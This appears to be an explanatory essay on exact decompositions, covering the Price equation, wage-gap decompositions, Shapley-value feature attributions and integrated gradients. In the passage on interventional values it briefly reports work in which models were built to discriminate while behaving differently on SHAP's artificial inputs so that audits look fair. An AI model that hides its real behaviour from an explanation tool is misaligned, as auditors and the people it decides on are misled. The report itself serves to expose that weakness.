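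The same assumption allows the breeder's equation to make predictions. Without the bias term, the response to selection equals the selection on the parents times the heritability. Suppose a farmer's hens lay 200 eggs a year on average, and the farmer breeds only from hens that average 220. If earlier generations suggest a heritability of 0.3, the daughters should average 206. They might actually average 205, because in a finite flock some hens with many daughters will also happen to have daughters that lay less than expected. The breeder's equation ignores such coincidences, so it is almost always slightly wrong as a record of what happened. The Price equation would give exactly 205, but it can't be calculated until the daughters have laid.

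### Glymour's objections

Glymour (2026) makes three objections to this analysis in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*. First, Okasha and Otsuka give reasons to apply the equation to cases where hidden common causes make the effects impossible to estimate, but then ignore the problem for simplicity. Second, their counterfactual account is poorly justified. Third, the partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account.

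The objection about hidden causes is serious for anyone with field data. Suppose parents in rich territories have more offspring, and bigger ones. Fitness then covaries with the offspring's size for a reason unrelated to the parents' size. Okasha and Otsuka set a covariance of this kind to zero for simplicity. If rich territories had also made the parents big, the covariance between the parents' size and fitness would be partly due to territory, and no one could tell how much from the records alone.

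Even so, the objection leaves some of the analysis intact. If territory explained A's success, giving both parents two offspring would still have lowered the average by 0.1, provided that brood size doesn't affect the offspring's traits. Unequal reproduction would still have made a difference of 0.20, but we could no longer claim that A's trait was responsible for A's extra offspring. The radiation example also shows that Okasha and Otsuka knew their reading fails when one factor affects everything.

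There are several ways to construct a counterfactual without selection in a larger population. One could make the broods equal in size, or keep their sizes and reassign them among the parents until the covariance vanished. Okasha and Otsuka prefer equal broods because reassignment would leave differences in fitness, but this is a judgement that another biologist might not share.

Partial derivatives don't avoid it. Multiply the strength of selection by s and the transmission bias by t, so that the actual population has s = t = 1. The change in the average trait is then

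Δz̄ = 0.25s − 0.10t − 0.05st.

The derivative of the change with respect to s is 0.25 − 0.05t, which is 0.20 at t = 1. Its derivative with respect to t is −0.10 − 0.05s, which is −0.15 at s = 1. Okasha and Otsuka got the same numbers by removing each process completely, and they still add up to 0.05. The methods agree because the change varies linearly with each strength when the other is fixed. For curved relations they would differ, and derivatives would have the advantage that no one has to imagine a world without selection. But taking a derivative with respect to s means holding t fixed, which is wrong if larger broods have smaller offspring.

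### One product rule in several sciences

Frank gets to counterfactuals by a shorter route, starting from the product rule that split the rise in revenue. Let q be the share of the population belonging to each parent's line. The shares of A and B are a half each before reproduction, and three quarters and one quarter after it. The average trait is q·z, which means multiplying each share by its trait and adding up. The product rule gives

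Δz̄ = Δq·z + q′·Δz.

In the example, the Price equation gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = 0.25 − 0.15. The rival equation takes the changes in the other order and gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.20 − 0.10. So choosing between the two equations is the same as choosing whether sales or the price changes first.

Frank derives Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection in the same way. Suppose half of a population carries a gene, and carriers have a fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The gene's average effect is then 0.4. After one generation of selection, 60 percent carry it. If the effect stays at 0.4, average fitness rises by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Fisher's theorem states that this increase always equals the variance in fitness due to the gene, which is also 0.04 here. But if competition gets harder as rivals get fitter, and everyone's fitness drops by 0.04, average fitness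 doesn't change. The exact split is then 0 = 0.04 − 0.04.

Fisher attributed only the first 0.04 to natural selection and the rest to a changed environment. He compared selection to a force such as gravity, which acts on a falling body even when friction slows it. Critics objected that selection itself often changes the environment and the effects of genes, as it does here. In the terms used for the seller who raises prices with orders, selection has a direct effect of 0.04 and a total effect of zero. Frank doesn't expect the two camps to agree and recommends understanding both.

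Economists use the product rule to study wage gaps. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, named after two economists who published it separately in 1973, fits one regression of wages on characteristics such as education for men and another for women. With x̄ for a group's average characteristics and b for what the labour market pays for them, the gap is

b(men)·(x̄(men) − x̄(women)) + x̄(women)·(b(men) − b(women)).

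The first term is the "explained" part of the pay gap, due to different characteristics, and the second is the "unexplained" part, due to different pay for the same characteristics. Fisher cared about the first term of his equation, but economists often care more about the unexplained part, because it may reveal discrimination.

Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, apply this to American workers in 2000. Men's wages were higher than women's by 0.233 on a logarithmic scale, or about a quarter. Differences in characteristics account for 0.197 of that, most of it from men's longer work experience, and the remaining 0.036 is unexplained. Discrimination could account for more than 0.036, because if it is one reason why women have less work experience, part of its effect is in the 0.197. Fortin and colleagues warn that for such reasons one can't generally interpret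 the terms causally, though a large term can suggest where to look for a mechanism.

They also state that asking what women would earn with men's characteristics means assuming the market would still reward characteristics in the same way. That assumption can fail. For example, the wages of non-union workers are a poor guide to what everyone would earn without unions, because abolishing unions would probably change non-union wages too.

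Using one group's coefficients instead of the other's can reverse the conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) analysed deaths among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher among men.

| Coefficients used for the explained part | Explained | Unexplained | Total |
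|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | +0.021 | +0.014 | 0.035 |
| Men's | −0.007 | +0.042 | 0.035 |

Men appear to die more often partly because they arrive in worse condition when the calculation uses the women's coefficients, but their condition appears to be a slight advantage when it uses the men's, although the −0.007 is too small to distinguish from zero. The results differ because several measurements on admission were associated with a higher risk of death for women and a lower one for men.

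Using ordinary linear regression, Quintero and colleagues found at least one such change of sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the patients, though only two were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With a transformer trained to make predictions from tables, they found changes of sign in 76 subsets, of which 19 were significant. They also prove that reversals can occur even with unlimited data. Averaging the two splits, as the Shapley value does, would give an explained part of +0.007 and hide the disagreement, so they recommend reporting both splits.

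A third option is to show the interaction as a separate term, as Giesecke and Jann do in *Decomposition methods*. The death-rate gap is then 0.021 + 0.042 − 0.028 if we start from the women's side and −0.007 + 0.014 + 0.028 if we start from the men's, with the interaction as the last term. We still have to choose a starting point, and the sign of the interaction depends on that choice.

### From regressions to learning algorithms

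Frank also includes backpropagation, though he describes the connection in words rather than deriving it. Backpropagation is used to train neural networks, and it applies the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error. Suppose a toy network's output is 2 × a × c, with a = 3 and c = 4. The derivative of the output is 8 with respect to a and 6 with respect to c. Raising both by 1 increases the output by 16, from 24 to 40. The derivatives account for 14 of that increase, and the other 2 comes from the interaction between a and c. Raising both by 0.01 increases the output by 0.1402, of which the interaction contributes only 0.0002. Interactions can mostly be ignored in training because the steps are small.

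The algebra is the same in all these fields, but the coefficients come from different sources. The 8 in the toy network comes from the network's computation, and anyone can check it by changing a and running the network again. Researchers usually estimate a gene's average effect or the market reward for education by regression on observed cases, and a hidden common cause can make the estimate wrong. For Frank, causality enters with the choice of what to hold fixed. That choice makes the question precise, but the regression coefficient is the right answer only under the kind of assumption that Okasha and Otsuka put into their graph.

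*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends the unification to most common learning algorithms. Frank writes each update as the sum of a push towards better performance, rescaled to suit the problem, a bias such as momentum, and noise. He calls this law a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis". He also distinguishes the Price equation, which defines fitness from the outcome as a type's new share divided by its old one, from an algorithm, which starts with a rule and computes the outcome.

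Only a rule that exists independently of an outcome can explain that outcome. Likewise, *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) argues that inferring a selection pressure solely from the change it is supposed to explain only renames the change.

### Four questions for an exact sum

The debate suggests four questions to ask about any exact decomposition before reading its terms as causes.

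One test is whether an intervention defines each term. Someone who attributes −0.15 to transmission should be able to say what to change, what to hold fixed, and what would happen to the total. Van Veelen's joke version of the equation fails this test because another Danish victory at Eurovision would not change the population.

The interaction must be counted exactly once, or the terms won't add up to the total. Adding the interaction to a term reverses that term's sign if the interaction is larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign, as happened to the +0.021 in the hospital data, where the interaction was −0.028.

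One has to measure the coefficients again in a different population, or from a different baseline, to see whether they change. As van Veelen's populations showed, if they do, something is missing, but a coefficient that stays the same can still belong to a gene that has no effect.

Reading a term as a cause assumes a causal structure, and testing that assumption takes evidence beyond the sum, which is the same under rival structures. With the deer, one could move a slow animal in with a fast partner and count its offspring. If it still had two, that would suggest that partners don't matter, while a different number would suggest that they do. Biologists can rarely make such swaps in the wild, but they are easy to make in a neural network.

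## Shapley values: sharing an output among input features

In the revenue example, averaging over the two orders of change attributed 5 dollars of the rise to the price, which is the price's Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this averaging rule in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed SHAP, which applies the rule to the inputs of machine-learning models. SHAP has become one of the most widely used ways to explain a single prediction.

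### Averaging over orderings

Here, the input features are the members of the group. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S count as present, so v(∅) is the output with no features and v(N) is the output with all of them. A feature's marginal contribution to a set is the change in v when the feature joins that set. Its Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could join.

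Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have at least one of two mutations. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and an absent feature counts as off. For a beetle that is warm and has both mutations, the marginal contributions are:

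| Order of joining | Warmth | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warmth, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, warmth, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, warmth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, warmth, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, warmth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of features that come before feature i. With d features in all,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

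where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come first. For warmth, the four sets give 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which is over a million for 20 features, so most programs estimate the shares from a sample. Within any one order, the contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), because each is measured from the value of v reached by the previous one, so even a single sampled order gives shares with the right total. KernelSHAP, the default estimator for arbitrary models, fits the shares by regression and imposes the right total as a constraint. With both methods, the sum is exact even when the individual shares are poorly estimated.

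### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Shapley's rule has four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). This is completeness under another name.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same contribution to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

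Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, starts with value functions that equal 1 if every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T get nothing by the dummy property, and each of the |T| members gets 1/|T| by symmetry and efficiency. Every other value function is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines the rest. The beetle's value function is (warmth and mutation 1) + (warmth and mutation 2) − (warmth and both mutations). Warmth therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each mutation gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

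If one property is dropped, other rules can satisfy the rest. Without symmetry, one can use a single fixed order, as Frank did with revenue. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses such an order to refute Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem, which omits symmetry on the grounds that it is redundant. For the product of three features that all equal 1, a fixed order assigns the whole output to the last feature and still meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless state the theorem in the refuted form.

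Without linearity, one can give dummy features nothing and divide the total equally among the others, which would give the beetle's warmth and mutations a third each. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists have long regarded linearity as a mathematical convenience, less innocuous than the other properties. It is hard to say why an explanation of one model should depend on how that model splits into a sum of others.

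The theorem also takes the value function as given. In Shapley's games, this function is the amount each group of players would earn. A model with ten inputs has no output for just six of them until someone chooses values for the other four. Different choices give such different shares that Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any particular explanation.

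### Three functions with the same shares

Even when everyone agrees on the value function, the shares leave out much of a model's behaviour. Take two on-off inputs, both on, and a baseline with both off. Here are three models whose output rises from 0 to 1:

| Model | Output with one input on | Shares | Fall in output when one input goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
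| OR (either is enough) | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Average of the two inputs | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |

With AND, the second input to join contributes everything, and with OR the first one does. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so it gets 1/2 in both models. Suppose the inputs are a borrower's two jobs and the output is the bank's decision to lend. If she lost one job, the bank would refuse the loan under AND but still lend under OR, even though the jobs' shares are 1/2 and 1/2 in both models.

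The interaction separates the three models. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of the Shapley value, the Shapley–Taylor index, that gives shares to groups of features as well as to single ones. For two features, each gets the effect it has alone and the pair gets the interaction:

- AND: 0 + 0 + 1 = 1
- OR: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1
- Average: 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1

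These sums are still exact, but we can now use them to calculate how much the output drops when an input is turned off. Adding that input's own term to the interaction term gives drops of 1, 0 and 1/2.

Including interactions between pairs of features makes the explanation longer. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936. With more than two features, the index also averages each pair's interaction over different sets of the other features, so computing it takes many more runs of the model. Pairs may not be enough either, because three features can interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair, and the same image has 80 million triples. Including interactions of every size gives 2^d − 1 terms. These determine v for every set of features, but listing them is no shorter than giving a complete table of v's values.

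### What an absent feature means

There are three common ways to fill in the features treated as absent. The first takes their values from a single baseline input. The second draws them at random from the data, regardless of the present features, which gives the interventional (or marginal) Shapley value. The third averages over only the cases in the data that match the present features, which gives the conditional Shapley value. The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, but features are rarely independent.

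Suppose a college scores applicants 1 if they passed a test and 0 if they failed. Half of them passed, and in the college's records exactly the same half had private tutoring. The model reads only the test result, x₁, while the tutoring record, x₂, is an exact copy of it. For an applicant who had tutoring and passed, v(∅) is 1/2, and v is 1 whenever the test result is present. Everything depends on v when only the tutoring is present:

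- **Interventional:** the test result comes from a random applicant, so v is 1/2. The shares are 1/2 for the test and 0 for the tutoring.
- **Conditional:** everyone with tutoring passed, so v is 1. The shares are 1/4 and 1/4.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example, without the college, to argue for interventional values. The dummy property applies to the value function rather than to the model, so it does not by itself rule out credit for a feature the model doesn't use. The conditional value function changes when x₂ is added to the empty set, even though the model never uses x₂. It has the same shape as OR, since either feature is enough to raise it from 1/2 to 1.

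Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs are causes of its output. To find an input's effect, one sets it by hand and leaves the others as they were. The interventional version simulates this, and it requires no knowledge of how tutoring and test results are related in the real world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the definition was wrong and the approximation was right, and they wanted to stop others from "improving" the approximation. They report that SHAP's program for decision trees has since changed to fit their view.

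In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) made one such improvement by extending KernelSHAP to account for correlations. They warn that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur. For example, suppose the college's program has a fault that gives a score of 10 to anyone with tutoring who failed the test. No such applicant exists, so the program still scores every real applicant correctly. But the interventional share changes from 1/2 to −2 for the test and from 0 to +2.5 for the tutoring, while the conditional shares both stay at 1/4.

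Someone debugging the program would want to find the fault, but an applicant would get a bizarre explanation of an ordinary decision. The weakness can also be exploited. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, which makes the explanations look fair. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional values throughout, on the grounds that the alternatives overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data.

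Conditional values also have practical problems. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the other seven also got non-zero conditional shares. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten shares became identical. With noise, no two patients have the same value on any measurement, so a single measurement identifies the patient, and whichever measurement comes first in an order gets all the credit. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the shares then depend on how close two values must be to count as similar.

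Conditional shares also depend on how many columns the data has. Kumar and colleagues give formulas for what happens when a feature appears twice. If a model computes AND from two independent coin flips, and both are on, each flip gets a share of 3/8. If the second flip appears in two columns, each of those columns gets 1/6 and the first flip's share rises to 5/12, even though the coins and the outputs are the same.

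An interventional value measures how the output changes if someone changes what the program reads, while a conditional value measures how much one learns about the output from finding out a feature. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's program reads the applicant's ethnicity needs the interventional value. If the program uses postcodes as a stand-in instead of reading ethnicity, the interventional value for ethnicity will be zero, but the conditional value may reveal the stand-in. However, the conditional value can't show whether the program reads ethnicity directly or uses a stand-in.

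Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, which lets the user choose the comparison. For an applicant who was refused a loan, the baseline can have the same age and differ only in things that people can change. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method with a longer list of properties, including that a feature's units don't matter. But the shares still depend on which baseline the user chooses. For AND, a baseline with the first input on changes the shares from 1/2 and 1/2 to 0 and 1.

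### Causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues are explicit that they mean causes of the program's output, not causes in life. Editing the tutoring field on an application form would not affect the college's score. Giving a student tutoring might, if it helps her pass the test. To cover that case, the value function has to follow the effects of an intervention through the world:

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = x_S)].

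This is the average outcome Y when someone sets the features in S to the applicant's values and everything downstream responds. The resulting shares are called do-Shapley values or causal Shapley values. They require a causal graph, because the records are the same whether tutoring leads to passing or wealthy parents lead to both tutoring and passing. If tutoring leads to passing, v with only tutoring present is 1 and the shares are 1/4 each. If wealth leads to both, that v is 1/2 and tutoring's share is 0.

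Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) show in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* how to use the causal graph to reduce the computation. In a chain where x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃ and x₃ affects the outcome, once x₃ is set by hand, setting x₁ or x₂ as well doesn't change the outcome. Many sets of features therefore have the same value, and their algorithm computes each distinct value only once. A chain of 20 variables has about a million sets of features but only about 20 distinct values. If all 20 variables affect the outcome directly, the algorithm saves no computation. The causal graphs that Witter and colleagues obtained from real data usually fall between these two cases.

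They also make it easier to check whether the data can answer the question. Hidden common causes can make it impossible to determine from the data the effect of intervening on a set of variables, and one such set makes the whole calculation invalid. They prove that checking the interventions on single variables is enough, so 20 variables need 20 checks. Both the checks and the exact values depend on the accuracy of the causal graph.

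The causal graph also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If tutoring leads to passing, tutoring always comes first and gets the whole 1/2.

| Method | Assumption about the world | Test result | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | none | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | none | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| do-Shapley | wealth leads to both | 1/2 | 0 |
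| do-Shapley | tutoring leads to passing | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | tutoring leads to passing | 0 | 1/2 |

Every row adds up to 1/2, and the last two rows assume the same graph. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize seven existing Shapley variants, objecting, for example, that asymmetric values never credit a cause for what it contributes in combination with its effects. They propose crediting the arrows of the graph instead, and prove that theirs is the only method with four properties they consider essential. Like Shapley's theorem, this proof will only persuade people who want those properties.

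When the graph is unknown, one can try to learn it from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm that tests which variables are independent of each other, and it reduces the shares of features with weak estimated effects. Such tests often can't determine the direction of an arrow. For example, with data only on tutoring and test results, they couldn't tell which came first. The reduced shares no longer add up to the required total, so Ng and colleagues multiply them all by the factor that restores it. They then prove that their method satisfies efficiency, but this rescaling would make almost any list of numbers satisfy it.

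### What a zero share means

By the dummy property, a feature that never changes the value function gets a share of zero. A feature that does have an effect can also get zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*. People often wrongly infer that a share of zero means no effect. For example, exclusive or outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both on, each input contributes +1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, so both shares are zero. The shares correctly add up to the difference between the output of 0 and the baseline output of 0, yet switching off either input changes the output to 1. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common, and they know of no study that has measured how often it happens.

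A non-zero share can mislead too. Shapley values can also divide up a model's accuracy, with v measuring how well the model predicts from each set of features. In a chain where x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃ and x₃ affects the outcome, a model that has x₃ gains nothing from the other two. But x₁ still gets a share because it improves predictions in sets without x₃. In simulations with two such chains, a Shapley-based method called SAGE gave these superfluous features more credit than any other method tested did.

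Two papers on logical functions criticize Shapley values more strongly. They count a feature as relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can get a Shapley value of zero while irrelevant ones get a nonzero one, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables.

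The milder of these faults already occurs with OR. Suppose the first input is on, the second is off, and absent inputs are equally likely to be on or off. The first input alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant, but the first gets a share of 3/8 and the second gets −1/8. The second input's share is a mistake if the question is what guaranteed this output, but reasonable if the question is what to expect before knowing the first input, since learning that the second is off lowers the chance of a 1 from 3/4 to 1/2.

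Raskutti and colleagues also tested MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest marginal contribution instead of the average. It gave zero to the superfluous links of the chains, but also gave zero to every feature when the outcome depended on products of pairs. For AND and OR it would give zero to both inputs, since each contributes nothing in one of the two orders. Its values also no longer add up to the output.

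### Kumar's critique and a partial answer

Kumar and colleagues raised many of these problems in 2020 and concluded that the Shapley value is ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. They regard the choice of value function as a catch-22, because one option uses unrealistic inputs and the other requires extra modelling. Some of their objections apply to both options. For example, if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, all of them get equal shares. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2, even though adding 1 to the first input raises the output by 0.1 and adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

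A share can also mislead someone deciding how to change an input. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input and output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a share of +2. This is the highest possible output, but the positive share might lead that person to conclude that raising x would increase it further. A study that Kumar and colleagues cite found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's results and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

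Sarpong and Commey give the best answer to such complaints. They argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they make different comparisons. They also cite an impossibility theorem showing that no single method can have every desirable property. They want authors to state which value function and baseline they used.

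Reporting the baseline and the definition of the value function helps with the disagreement between conditional and interventional values, where each side is right about its own question. It doesn't help with AND and OR, because both are the same in the two cases and the reader still can't tell what happens when one input is switched off. The author would also have to report the interaction between the inputs, or switch one off and run the model again.

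## Integrated gradients and the limits of attributions that add up

Shapley values come from switching features from absent to present, one at a time. But a neural network also has outputs for inputs in between, such as an image with a pixel at half its original brightness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which uses these intermediate inputs, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves all the features together from the baseline to the input and credits each with the change in output that its own movement produces along the way.

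### Adding up slopes along a path

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output when only feature i changes, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. Suppose the features move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that at time t, between 0 and 1, they are at x′ + t(x − x′). In a short time dt, feature i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dt, which changes the output by about that amount times the slope. Adding up these small changes gives feature i's attribution:

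IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

To see why the attributions have completeness, let g(t) be the model's output at time t. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

g′(t) = Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

with the slopes taken at the current point. The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the integral of a rate of change is the total change. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 therefore gives

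g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) = Σ IGᵢ.

The same argument works for a curved path γ(t) between the same endpoints. Feature i then moves at the rate γᵢ′(t) instead of xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the sum is the same, but each feature's attribution can depend on the path. Similarly, a hiker gains the same height between a village and a summit by any route, but the route affects how much of the climb happens while walking east and how much while walking north.

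Programs approximate the integral by averaging the slope at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right value, and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is off. For x₁ × x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the exact total is 1, and their formula gives 1.1 with 10 points and 1.01 with 100. Checking the total can reveal a poor approximation but not a bad path or baseline, because the exact integral gives the right total for any path and baseline.

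Completeness can fail where the slopes don't exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the original proof too loose for real networks and repaired it by requiring slopes at almost every point of the path. The larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), breaks this condition on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the inputs are equal along the whole line and the function has no slope where they are equal. Software still returns an answer, but it depends on how the network computes the maximum. Networks often use ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If the software treats ReLU's slope at 0 as 0, it attributes the whole output to x₂. If the same function is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, it attributes the whole output to x₁.

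### One product, many exact answers

Even with a smooth function the path matters. Here are the attributions for f = x₁ × x₂, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1):

| Path | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ moves, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ moves, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂. If x₁ changes while x₂ is still 0, the slope stays at 0 and so x₁'s attribution is 0. Along the straight line, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. The two paths along the edges correspond to the two orders of change in the revenue example. The straight line splits the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂, as averaging over the two orders did.

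Lerma and Lucas point out that if the path is plotted with x₁ on the horizontal axis, x₁'s attribution is the area under the path and x₂'s is the area above it. The two areas fill a square of area 1, so bending the path can give x₁ any share between 0 and 1.

If the path may also double back, the shares can fall outside that range. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the same function with the input (1, 0), where the output is 0, as it is at the baseline. A path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0) gives +1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. These shares correctly sum to 0, but x₂ gets a nonzero share even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

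### The case for the straight line

One can rule out such detours by requiring that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving the features towards their input values never lowers the output. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that, at least for smooth functions, any method with this property, completeness, linearity and the dummy property is an average over paths on which no feature moves away from its input value. Shapley values with a single baseline average over all such paths along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input, and integrated gradients uses the straight line between them.

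Lerma and Lucas found paths other than the straight line that always treat interchangeable features alike, which Sundararajan and colleagues had argued was impossible. The requirement applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value, so a path can bend in all other cases without violating it. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

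Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by also requiring that attributions stay the same when units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If every feature differs between the start and end points, a change of units can turn those points into (0, 0, …) and (1, 1, …). Treating features equally then requires them all to have the same value at each point along the path, which makes the path a straight line. It stays straight when the units are changed back.

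That is a good argument for the straight line as the least arbitrary single path, but it isn't evidence that real inputs or the network's computation follow that line. An applicant's age and income don't grow from zero in fixed proportion, and a network classifying a bright picture doesn't first process dimmer versions of it.

The straight-line path used by integrated gradients can also give different attributions from Shapley values when neither is obviously wrong. Suppose a kitchen has enough dough for one pizza and enough cheese for three, so it can make min(1, 3) = 1 pizza. Integrated gradients starts from an empty kitchen and adds both ingredients in proportion. Dough is always scarcer along this path, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values give each ingredient 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function but not the pizza example, concede that preferring one answer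 is "somewhat subjective". More dough would allow more pizza and more cheese wouldn't, which favours giving dough all the credit. But that leaves cheese with no credit, even though the kitchen couldn't make the pizza without it.

Other papers propose paths that depend on the problem. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows known causal relations among the inputs, much as do-Shapley values do. On single-cell data, it recovered the proteins that drive a cell's response better than the other methods tested, and it scaled to thousands of genes.

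### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model output close to zero, such as a black image. A low output alone is not enough, because a picture of a microscope, slightly altered to fool the network, might score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope.

With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution however the network uses it, because each attribution contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If a network recognises magpies by their black heads, the head therefore gets zero attribution. A white baseline has the same effect on the white belly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several alternatives for images and finds that each makes an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

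*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how much the choice matters, using 500 images and a standard image classifier. A method scores higher below if inserting its top-ranked pixels raises the classifier's output quickly and deleting them lowers it quickly.

| Path | All-zero image | Average colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
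| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral (coarse detail before fine) | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With the straight-line path, replacing the all-zero baseline with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles the score. The score varies least for the spectral path, which the paper proposes, but that path still does much better than the guided path with one baseline and slightly worse with another.

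### A flat function with a full attribution

The model f(x) = min(x, 1) has one feature. On the path from the baseline 0 to the input x = 2, the slope is 1 until x reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Yet raising x to 2.5 or lowering it to 1.5 does not change the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for their method with this function, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The plain gradient at x = 2 is 0, so anyone relying on it would conclude that x doesn't matter, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline. They consider it a basic requirement that a feature gets some credit if it alone differs from the baseline and the output differs too.

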